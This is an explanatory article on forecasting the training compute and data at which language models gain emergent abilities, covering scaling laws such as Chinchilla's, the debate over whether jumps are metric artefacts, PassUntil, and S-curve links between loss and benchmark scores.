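# Forecasting the Compute and Data Needed for Emergent AI Abilities with Nonlinear Scaling Laws

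## What is being forecast: from training compute and data to new abilities

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. Their average prediction error falls so regularly with scale that a curve fitted to small models' results roughly predicts a larger model's. Particular skills improve less regularly. For example, several sizes of the same model can fail almost completely at three-digit addition before a still larger one gets most of the sums right. Forecasting an emergent ability means estimating how much computation and text a larger model will need for such a skill to appear, before anyone trains that model. The usual method is to fit a nonlinear curve to results from smaller models and extend it.

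Developers want these forecasts so that they can use cheap training runs to choose the data and design of an expensive one, as van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. Safety teams and governments want warning of dangerous abilities before a model has them. They often lack it because the appearance of new capabilities is hard to predict "even for developers", according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly.

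### Loss, parameters, tokens and training compute

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a training text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next. The loss is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95 nats. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or 7 in this example.

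Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, it is about 6ND. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N, for a total of about 6N per token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared this estimate with a detailed count for six models and found that the two agreed within about 10%.

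### The 2022 loss law

Hoffmann and colleagues, then at the AI company DeepMind, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted one formula to the final losses:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 estimates the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. These two penalties make up the reducible loss, the part that more parameters and data can remove. Using ten times as many parameters cuts the second term by a factor of only 2.2, and using ten times as many tokens cuts the third by a factor of only 1.9.

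The formula is named after Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results. Chinchilla has N = 70 billion parameters and was trained on D = 1.4 trillion tokens. The parameter term is then 0.083 and the data term 0.163, so the predicted loss is about 1.94 nats. Training compute is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

Hoffmann and colleagues were testing a claim about how to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and training tokens. Because compute is 6ND, more parameters (N) leave fewer training tokens (D), and compute-optimal training uses the division that gives the lowest loss. Three different estimation methods all indicated that parameters and tokens should increase in about equal proportion, which came to about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300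 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, which used roughly the same compute. Chinchilla also scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for training loss at a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use of a model may prefer to train a smaller one for longer, because it is cheaper to run.

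Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, revised these constants by recovering about 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart and repeating the fit. Their result, L = 1.82 + 482.0 / N^0.348 + 2085.4 / D^0.366, gives a loss of 1.97 nats for the worked case. They traced the discrepancy to rounding in the published figures and to fitting software that had stopped too early. The new constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, which is consistent with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla, whereas the 2022 constants as published imply about 70. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, later found that the parameter counts in the original paper were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the choice of count made no meaningful difference to the constants or to the ratio of tokens to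 parameters.

According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), training runs are still usually planned with this form of the law, with the constants refitted for each family of models. The law is better for deciding how to divide a budget than for predicting the loss of a much larger run. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that, on the original DeepMind data, the law's predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted models widened.

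### Emergent abilities

A loss of 1.94 nats is little help in judging whether a model can add. That requires a task score, such as the share of questions the model answers correctly, and task scores do not always change as smoothly as the loss. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They argued that such an ability therefore could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. The score stays near chance up to some scale, the emergence threshold, and then rises well above chance.

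"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" reports that the ability to add and subtract three-digit numbers appeared in OpenAI's GPT-3 family at 13 billion parameters and 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, took far more compute. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it even at their largest sizes, around 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The first model to beat chance was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

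Wei and colleagues warned against reading such figures as fixed properties of an ability. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3's scores rose above the floor at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, while Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance although GPT-3 and LaMDA, both larger and trained with more compute, did not. Better training data may explain the difference, but nobody had run the experiments that would settle it. The threshold for an ability therefore depends on the training recipe and on how the question is asked.

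Those 14 tasks come from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests, whose creators had already tried to measure abruptness. Their measure, breakthroughness, is the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a series of models, divided by the typical step from one model to the next (formally, the square root of the median squared step). It is positive if the scores rise with scale. A companion measure, linearity, uses the mean of the squared steps instead of the median, so a single large jump lowers it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10, so breakthroughness is 8.5, while linearity is only about 2.1. If the scores had risen from 5% to 90% in equal steps, both measures would have been 3.

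Naming chemical elements and recognising figures of speech were among the tasks with high breakthroughness. The measure can sort tasks only after the jump appears in the data, so it cannot predict where a threshold will be. It also depends on chance in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a counting task with the same data and settings but different random starting points. Some series rose abruptly and others almost in a straight line.

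### The forecast as an inverse problem

The loss law gives the loss L for a chosen number of parameters N and amount of training data D. A forecaster of abilities has to work backwards from a target score, first finding the loss at which models reach it and then the parameters, data and compute that produce this loss.

The compute needed for an ability depends on the accuracy chosen as the target. Berti and colleagues report, from earlier work, that GPT-3 scored 1% on three-digit addition with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Wei and colleagues placed the threshold at the 13-billion model, which still got more than nine sums in ten wrong. Reaching 80% took the largest model and 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, over 13 times as much compute as the 13-billion model used.

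To convert a score to a loss, the forecaster needs a curve called a link function. There is good evidence that such curves exist, at least within one family of models. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them at intervals during training. Models with equal loss had about equal scores, whatever their size. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, all three models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) describes the same pattern for six "breakthrough" BIG-bench tasks, on which scores improved steeply once perplexity fell below 8, a loss of about 2.1.

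The last step is to invert the loss law, which gives many combinations of model size and data for a single loss. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the model that reaches 2.2 nats with the least compute has about 5.6 billion parameters and is trained on 117 billion tokens, for 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP. A model with 3 billion parameters can reach the same loss with about 260 billion tokens and a fifth more compute. A model with 1 billion parameters would need about 26 trillion tokens, and below about 0.8 billion parameters no amount of text would be enough, because the parameter term alone keeps the loss too high. A forecast of compute alone is therefore incomplete unless it also assumes how the developer will divide that compute between model size and data.

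This calculation illustrates the arithmetic and is not a real forecast for MMLU. Loss depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, and the 2.2 comes from one corpus while the constants come from another. The mismatch shows in the 28 smaller models that Du and colleagues also trained, with up to 6 billion parameters and up to 500 billion tokens, which remained near chance on all four tests. A usable forecast needs a link function and a loss law from the same kind of model and data. Even then, the inversion magnifies small errors. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found equally good fits of the same law whose compute estimates for one target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

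### Forecasts before and after the rise

The difficulty of a forecast depends mostly on whether any available model already scores above chance. In a post-emergence forecast, some do, so the forecaster can extend the existing trend to estimate how fast the score will climb and where it will level off. In a pre-emergence forecast, every model is still at or near chance. Such scores are compatible with a threshold just beyond the largest model, one a thousand times further on, or no threshold at all.

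Word in Context shows how such a row can mislead. When GPT-3 failed the test at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was to blame, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM later passed without such a change, using roughly eight times the compute.

In the newest attempt to forecast an ability before it emerges, van Adrichem and colleagues used Delphi, a series of openly available models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, these models stay at the floor until about 10^22 FLOP, and the largest scores 25.9%. The researchers back-tested their forecasts by fitting curves to small models and comparing the predictions with the scores of larger, held-out models. An ordinary curve fitted to models of at most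 10^20 FLOP underpredicted the largest model's score by 13 percentage points. That forecast had a reach of 1,000, meaning that the target model used 1,000 times the largest compute used for fitting. Cutting the reach to 10 only reduced the shortfall to 12 points. The researchers came within 3 points, at the full reach of 1,000, by mixing each small model's next-token predictions with those of a stronger model that had the worked solution in its prompt. This help lifted the small models' scores off the floor. The researchers then fitted a single curve relating score to both compute and the amount of help, and used it to predict the score with no help.

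Researchers disagree about how to make these forecasts and whether to trust them at all. One group holds that all-or-nothing scoring creates the jump in scores, and that forecasters should extrapolate a finer measure of the same answers. A second group keeps the original score and relates it to loss, or to a measure of general ability, through an S-shaped link function. A third fits a curve with breaks, which are points on a log-log plot where its slope changes. A fourth argues that models below the threshold give no signal to extrapolate unless they are tested differently, with hints, fine-tuning or many repeated attempts. Sceptics doubt all of these methods because they think thresholds vary too much with the data, the random seed and the testing method for anyone to predict them from small models.

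## The view that the metric makes the jump

A test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can hide steady progress. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that reported emergent abilities come from such scoring and not from sudden changes in the models. If so, a forecaster can measure the steady progress in small models, extrapolate it to a larger one, and calculate that model's score.

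### From steady gains to a sudden rise

If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. That is about 0.1% for p = 0.5, 35% for p = 0.9, and 90% for p = 0.99. Exact match, the share of answers that agree with the correct one token for token, therefore stays near zero while p climbs to 0.5 and rises mostly after that. The average number of wrong tokens instead falls in proportion to the error rate per token, from 5 to 1 to 0.1 for the same values of p. Schaeffer and colleagues used a closely related count, token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one.

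In their mathematical model, a language model with N parameters has a loss of ℓ = (N/c)^α on each answer token, where c is positive and α is negative. It gets a token right with probability e^(−ℓ) and an answer of L tokens right with probability of about e^(−Lℓ). The probability of a correct answer therefore rises smoothly with N. A longer answer shifts this curve towards larger models without changing its shape on a logarithmic axis, so more of the small models fall on the flat part near zero.

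Small tests make the flat stretch look even flatter. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, which makes it look to the forecaster as if it cannot do the task at all.

Tokens are not really independent. For example, a mistake in carrying a digit can make several digits of a sum wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They use the formula as an approximation and rely on experiments to show that it roughly holds.

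### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and vision models

At the time, OpenAI offered outsiders access to four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues asked these models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped at the largest sizes. Token edit distance, calculated from the same outputs, improved smoothly. The researchers then generated more test questions to measure low accuracies, and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the p^L formula predicts.

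Most other models with reported emergent abilities were private, so the researchers turned to published BIG-bench results. They calculated breakthroughness for each combination of task, metric and model family, and found possible emergent abilities under at most 5 of the 39 metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Google had released LaMDA's outputs, so the researchers could rescore several of its jumps, which disappeared under the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities that a model gives to the options.

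Berti and colleagues deny that the abilities "evaporate" in the published charts. They also object that a combination of task, metric and model family counted as emergent only if its breakthroughness exceeded 100. Even a series that leaps from 20% to 90% in its last step can score below 10. On the other hand, BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and 10 model families, which makes tens of thousands of possible combinations. Some would show a jump by luck, and Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that earlier claims did not allow for this.

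The vision experiments created jumps where nobody had reported any, by changing the metric. The researchers trained small autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it, and found that the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff, the score rose abruptly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for labelling every image in a group correctly.

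These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more cautious, describing some reported abilities as mirages but explicitly leaving open that language models may have real emergent abilities.

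### Fitting a smooth quantity and converting it back

The formula for exact match leads to a forecasting method. If the score is e^(−Lℓ), then −ln(score) equals Lℓ. When ℓ follows a power law, so does −ln(score), which is then a straight line on a log-log plot. The forecaster fits that line to small models' values, extends it, and converts the result back into a score.

GPT-3's results on three-digit addition show the difference this makes. The 6-billion-parameter model got 1% of sums right and the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, so −ln(score) fell from 4.6 to 2.5. Extending the line to 175 billion parameters gives 0.34, which converts to a score of 72%. The actual score was 80%. A straight line through the raw percentages, plotted against the logarithm of model size, would have predicted 32%.

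Three rounded numbers are weak evidence, because rounding alone could change the forecast considerably. If the smallest model's true score had been 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast would have been 81%, and if it had been 1.5%, the forecast would have been 63%. The method also needs small models that succeed at least occasionally, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore advise forecasters to use continuous measures where possible, and otherwise to collect a lot of test data.

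### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It concerns HumanEval, a set of problems in which a model writes short Python functions and automatic tests check them. The pass rate for a problem is the share of the model's attempts that pass. OpenAI fitted this law to smaller models:

−mean[log(pass rate)] = α · C^(−k)

Here C is training compute, α and k are positive constants, and the mean is taken over a group of problems. The smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so the forecast has a reach of at least 1,000.

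OpenAI could not apply the law to every problem, because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. It needed problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The published chart covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

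OpenAI registered these forecasts before training ended, which makes them stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. Anyone who already knows how a score rises can find a transformation that straightens it. But the forecasts left out the 15 problems most likely to look emergent, and outsiders cannot repeat the exercise because OpenAI reported neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, such as GPT-4's performance on a test called hindsight neglect.

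A correct forecast of the mean log pass rate is not enough to predict the ordinary average score, because the forecaster also needs to know how pass rates vary from problem to problem. Suppose a model passes one problem in 1% of its attempts and another in 81%. Its ordinary average is 41%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of only 9%.

### PassUntil: measuring very low success rates

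In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to do openly what OpenAI had described only in outline. They agreed with Schaeffer and colleagues that ordinary tests are too coarse, but disagreed that forecasters should change the metric. They argued that edit distance gives too little information about the exact-match score that people want to know.

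Their method, PassUntil, keeps the original pass-or-fail test and repeats it. The model answers the same question until it has passed r times, and the researchers estimate its success rate as r/K, where K is the number of attempts. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after 100,000 attempts, so they could detect success rates of about one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would score as zero.

They fitted the law PU = exp(−c·N^(−a)), where PU is the estimated success rate, N is the number of parameters, and c and a are positive constants. They derived it by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a correct answer, much as in the ten-token example. The derivation assumes that a good enough model could get every token right with near certainty, and that the loss on every token falls at the same rate. If the law holds, log(−log PU) is a straight line when plotted against log N.

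Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and the other on code mixed with general text. They fitted the law to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the scores of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. They tried fitting one curve to the average score on a test. They also tried fitting a separate curve to each question, because easy questions reach 100% while hard ones are still near zero. When small models had too few successes on a hard question, the researchers used the loss on its reference answer to help estimate the success rate.

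| Test (training data) | Actual score | Forecast from one curve (error) | Forecast from separate curves (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 5.990% | 6.550% (+9%) | 5.987% (−0.05%) |
| HumanEval (code and text) | 4.279% | 5.191% (+21%) | 4.402% (+2.9%) |
| Date Understanding (code and text) | 0.346% | 0.377% (+9%) | 0.352% (+1.7%) |
| Emoji Movie (code and text) | 0.261% | 0.238% (−9%) | 0.311% (+19%) |

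The errors are percentages of the actual score. The 0.05% error became the paper's headline result, but it is the smallest of four, and separate curves did worse than a single one on Emoji Movie, in which the model names a film from a row of emoji. All the forecasts covered only a small increase in compute. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size, and the 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.6 times as much as the largest model in the fit. PassUntil shows that measurable progress exists below the level that ordinary tests can detect, but not that this progress can be forecast across a thousandfold increase in compute.

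It also has trouble with tasks where improvement speeds up, which Hu and colleagues call "accelerated emergence". They tested eight tasks in which the model has to pick up a strange pattern from four examples. On five of them, the plot of log(−log PU) against log N curved downwards, so a straight line fitted to the smaller models would have underpredicted the performance of the larger ones. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

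A common explanation for jumps is that a task has many steps and the model must get all of them right. Hu and colleagues proved that, if success on each step follows their law, combining the steps bends the curve the other way, because the easy steps improve quickly at first and the hardest step then limits the model. They suggest instead that a model may have several mechanisms for solving a task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as the model grows. This idea fitted the curves better, but they had not used it to forecast.

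### Wrong answers in multiple-choice tests

PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice tests, because guessing among four options already succeeds a quarter of the time. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which all three *Mirage* authors co-wrote, identifies a deeper problem with such tests. It studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how closely several measures of the model's answer tracked training compute.

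The calculation starts with the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could write. Taking the exponential gives the ordinary probability. Dividing this by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct option's share. One can then calculate either the Brier score or accuracy from the shares. Accuracy is 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise. The results below are for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions.

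| Measure | Questions whose rank correlation with compute exceeds 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct answer | About 90% |
| Probability of the correct answer | About 90% |
| Correct answer's share among the options | About 40% |
| Brier score | About 40% |
| Accuracy | Fewer still |

Taking the exponential changes nothing here, because it keeps the models in the same order. The big loss comes from dividing by the total probability of the options, which brings in the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and divides the other 0.6 among three wrong ones. It answers correctly if each wrong option gets 0.2, but incorrectly if one gets all 0.6. The correct option has a probability of 0.4 in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of that probability would not determine the score.

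The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Across benchmarks, model families and summary statistics, the measures came out in this order in 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the type of correlation. Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem, because the changes do not simply cancel out. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either was close to overtaking the correct one.

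This weakens the earlier advice to use continuous measures. The Brier score is continuous and can remove a jump from a chart, but it restored almost none of the link with compute, so a smooth curve can still be hard to predict.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose also forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. The probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, so there may be trends to fit. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers left open whether anyone could extrapolate it. Forecasters could instead avoid multiple choice and let the model write its answer, as HumanEval does.

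Continuous measures also remain useful for easier decisions, such as choosing between training corpora. A developer can choose correctly without knowing at what scale a score will start to rise. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 corpora using small models of 14 sizes. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), likelihood-based measures made results on MMLU, HumanEval and three other benchmarks over 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target compute.

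### Tasks that stay flat under continuous measures

Some scores stay at chance even without all-or-nothing scoring. Du and colleagues found that four tests stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats. They rescored two of them, MMLU and the Chinese exam C-Eval, using the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Both measures began to improve on guessing only at the same loss threshold as accuracy. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also found emergence under a continuous probability measure on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

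The Brier score fell before the threshold, but Du and colleagues explain why this was not early progress. On a question with four options, a model that always gives each a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 0 when A is correct and 2 when it is not, for an average of 1.5. Neither model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, yet the first has half the error of the second. Only a score below 0.75 shows any knowledge of the answers.

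They applied the same test to the LaMDA results in *Mirage*. Assuming the published Brier scores were divided by the number of options, guessing would score 0.25 on two of the four tasks shown, 0.1875 on another and 0.16 on the last. Only the largest LaMDA model beat those figures. On this reading, the smooth curves show small models becoming less overconfident, and the ability still appears only at the largest size.

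Results on RACE, a reading-comprehension exam, give another reason to doubt that the metric is the whole explanation. RACE uses multiple-choice questions and all-or-nothing scoring, as MMLU does, but models improve on it from the start of training. Du and colleagues suspect that this is because RACE is easier, since it supplies the passage each question is about, while MMLU requires a broad range of outside knowledge.

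They therefore define emergence by loss. The score, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero, is 0 until the loss L falls below a threshold η, and then rises as L falls further. For a fixed amount of training data, they use the loss law L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are positive constants. The ability then appears at

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

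This gives the required model size once η is known, and the same η can be applied to models of other sizes. But Du and colleagues found η from models that had already crossed it, and their formula cannot find it from models that all score at chance.

Defenders of smooth measures can reply that both continuous measures in these tests compare the correct option with the wrong ones, and that the probability of the correct answer alone may improve much earlier. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* found this earlier improvement on almost all BIG-bench tasks. Du and colleagues answer that the wrong options became more probable too, and that the two separated only near the end of training. The two sides mostly agree on these facts, but it is still unclear whether anything in the early, shared rise can be used to predict when the correct and wrong answers will separate.

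The *Mirage* paper allowed that some jumps might be real. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It cites sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples, and in models' internal representations during a single training run.

### When only the right answer counts

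Even where a smooth measure exists, it may not be the one that matters. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants exactly 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and show little about whether the model can add. Wei accepts that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict the all-or-nothing score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He also gives cases where softer scoring does not remove the jump. For example, when models transcribe words into the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself has a large kink.

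The forecasts by OpenAI and Hu and colleagues partly answer this objection, because both concern whether code passes its tests, with no partial credit. But neither shows that the method works for an ability that small models never display, and PassUntil has not been shown to work over a large gap in compute.

How much a low success rate matters depends on the task. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand independent tries. If answers are easy to check, as they often are with code, that may already be a useful or dangerous ability, and an exact-match score near zero would be falsely reassuring. If the model gets only one try, the forecaster has to know when the success rate will become high.

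That is a much longer extrapolation. In the ten-token example, going from 0.1% to 90% exact match means cutting the loss per token from 0.69 to 0.01 nats, a factor of 69. The model would need about 1.3 million times as much compute if each tenfold increase in compute halved that loss, but about 230,000 times as much if each increase cut it by a factor of 2.2. A small error in the slope of the smooth law can therefore change the compute forecast several-fold, even when the law is correct.

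## The view that scores follow an S-curve in loss or general ability

Other forecasters keep the ordinary all-or-nothing score and fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that relates it to loss or general ability. On this view, an emergent ability is one whose curve has a long flat start. The rise looks like a jump when none of the tested models fall on the steep part of the curve, which can happen when researchers test only a few.

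### From compute to loss to score

The forecast has two steps. The loss law gives the loss L of a planned model, and the link function converts it into a score S:

S = c + (m − c) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here c is the floor, the score a model gets by guessing, which is 0.25 when each question has four options. The ceiling m is the highest achievable score, which can be below 1 because some test questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer marked as correct. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling, and k sets the steepness of the curve. The forecaster usually knows c in advance and estimates m, L₀ and k from existing models.

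To work backwards from a target score, the forecaster first solves the link function for the loss:

L = L₀ + (1/k) · ln((m − S) / (S − c))

The loss law then gives the compute. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, and the best division between parameters and data, the reducible loss L − 1.82 shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.178). The earlier example needed 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP for 2.2 nats, so any other loss takes

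C = 3.9 × 10^21 × (0.38 / (L − 1.82))^5.6

Suppose a four-option test has a ceiling of 95%, a midpoint at 2.05 nats and a steepness k of 20. These numbers are invented, but they give a curve of a realistic shape:

| Target score | Loss needed (nats) | Training compute needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.18 | 5.4 × 10^21 |
| 60% | 2.05 | 6.5 × 10^22 |
| 80% | 1.985 | 4.2 × 10^23 |

Raising the score from 30% to 80% takes about 77 times as much compute, although the loss falls by only 0.19 nats. If the true midpoint were 2.03 nats instead of 2.05, a difference of 1%, the compute needed to reach 80% would double.

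### Extrapolations from GPT-3

Lukas Finnveden (2020) and David Owen (2024) extrapolated benchmark scores from loss or compute with straight lines or S-curves, as Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto note in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Finnveden began with the eight model sizes in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had trained all eight on 300 billion tokens, far more than was efficient for the smaller ones, so model size was a poor guide to what an efficient run would achieve. Finnveden therefore plotted scores against loss and used OpenAI's 2020 scaling law for loss to convert the loss into compute.

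The scores came from more than 20 benchmarks in 11 categories. Finnveden rescaled them so that guessing counted as 0 and the estimated best possible score as 1. Most categories improved at similar rates, but three stayed nearly flat until the largest models: arithmetic, unscrambling letters, and ANLI, logic questions people wrote to fool language models. Finnveden judged that near-perfect scores across the benchmarks would probably take 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's compute.

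Finnveden first fitted the curves to GPT-3 alone. Google's PaLM, which used about eight times as much compute, provided the first test in 2022. The curves tested against GPT-4 in 2023 were fitted to PaLM as well, but OpenAI had published GPT-4's results for only four of the benchmarks.

| New model | Above the curve | On the curve | Below the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | Common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension | Completing passages, resolving pronouns, factual questions |
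| GPT-4 | ARC Challenge (school science) | HellaSwag (how an everyday scene continues) | WinoGrande (resolving pronouns), DROP (reading and arithmetic) |

PaLM 2 followed much the same pattern as PaLM. For all three models, the average score was close to the forecast, although several categories scored above or below their forecasts. These errors partly cancelled out, so a good forecast of the average did not mean a good one for any particular skill.

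The average may also make the method look more accurate than it was, because it was unclear where on the curve to place the new models. Google had not reported PaLM's loss, PaLM 2's size came from a press leak, and the figure for GPT-4's compute was an outside estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Training methods had also improved since GPT-3, so a model that only matched the old trend arguably did slightly worse than it should have.

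The first step of the forecast, predicting loss from compute, also changed in 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers could reach a given loss with less compute than OpenAI's law implied. Even if the link between loss and score stayed the same, each score now required less compute. A forecaster who knows how scores depend on loss can therefore still be wrong about when a model will reach a given score.

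### Using the loss on the task itself

Later forecasters often measured the loss on a test's correct answers instead of on general text, most of which has little to do with the test. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for Llama 3, its 2024 family of models. Meta first related training compute to the loss on the correct option of each multiple-choice question, and then used an S-curve to convert that loss into accuracy.

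Bhagia and colleagues (2024) trained a "ladder" of small models specifically to predict a larger model's scores with a similar method. They got close fits on multiple-choice tests, where the correct option is the obvious text on which to measure the loss. The method is harder to apply when a model writes its own answer. For example, many different programs can solve the same coding problem, and Krajewski and colleagues point out that it is then unclear what to measure instead of the loss.

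Gadre and colleagues (2024) forecast the average over many tasks instead of each task separately. Averages are easier to forecast because individual errors can cancel, as they did in Finnveden's forecasts. Similarly, when Krajewski and colleagues fitted a single curve to the mean of ten benchmarks, its predictions for larger models were off by 1.2 percentage points on average, compared with 2.0 points for separate forecasts of twelve benchmarks. An average is useful for judging a model's overall progress but is little help in predicting when one particular ability will appear.

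### General ability in place of loss

A developer can train a series of increasingly large models on the same data, but outsiders have to use public models, which come from families with different data and training methods. Owen fitted curves relating scores to compute across several such families, even though the same compute may produce more ability in one family than in another.

Model families can differ greatly in how well they score for a given amount of compute. Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 used 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and scored 44% on MMLU, according to figures that Ruan and colleagues collected. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, used 4.6 times as much compute and scored 31%. Phi-1.5, a small model that Microsoft trained largely on synthetic text, matched Llama 2's score with about a seventieth of its compute, not counting the compute used to generate that text.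 Loss is no easier to compare across families, because each family splits text into tokens differently.

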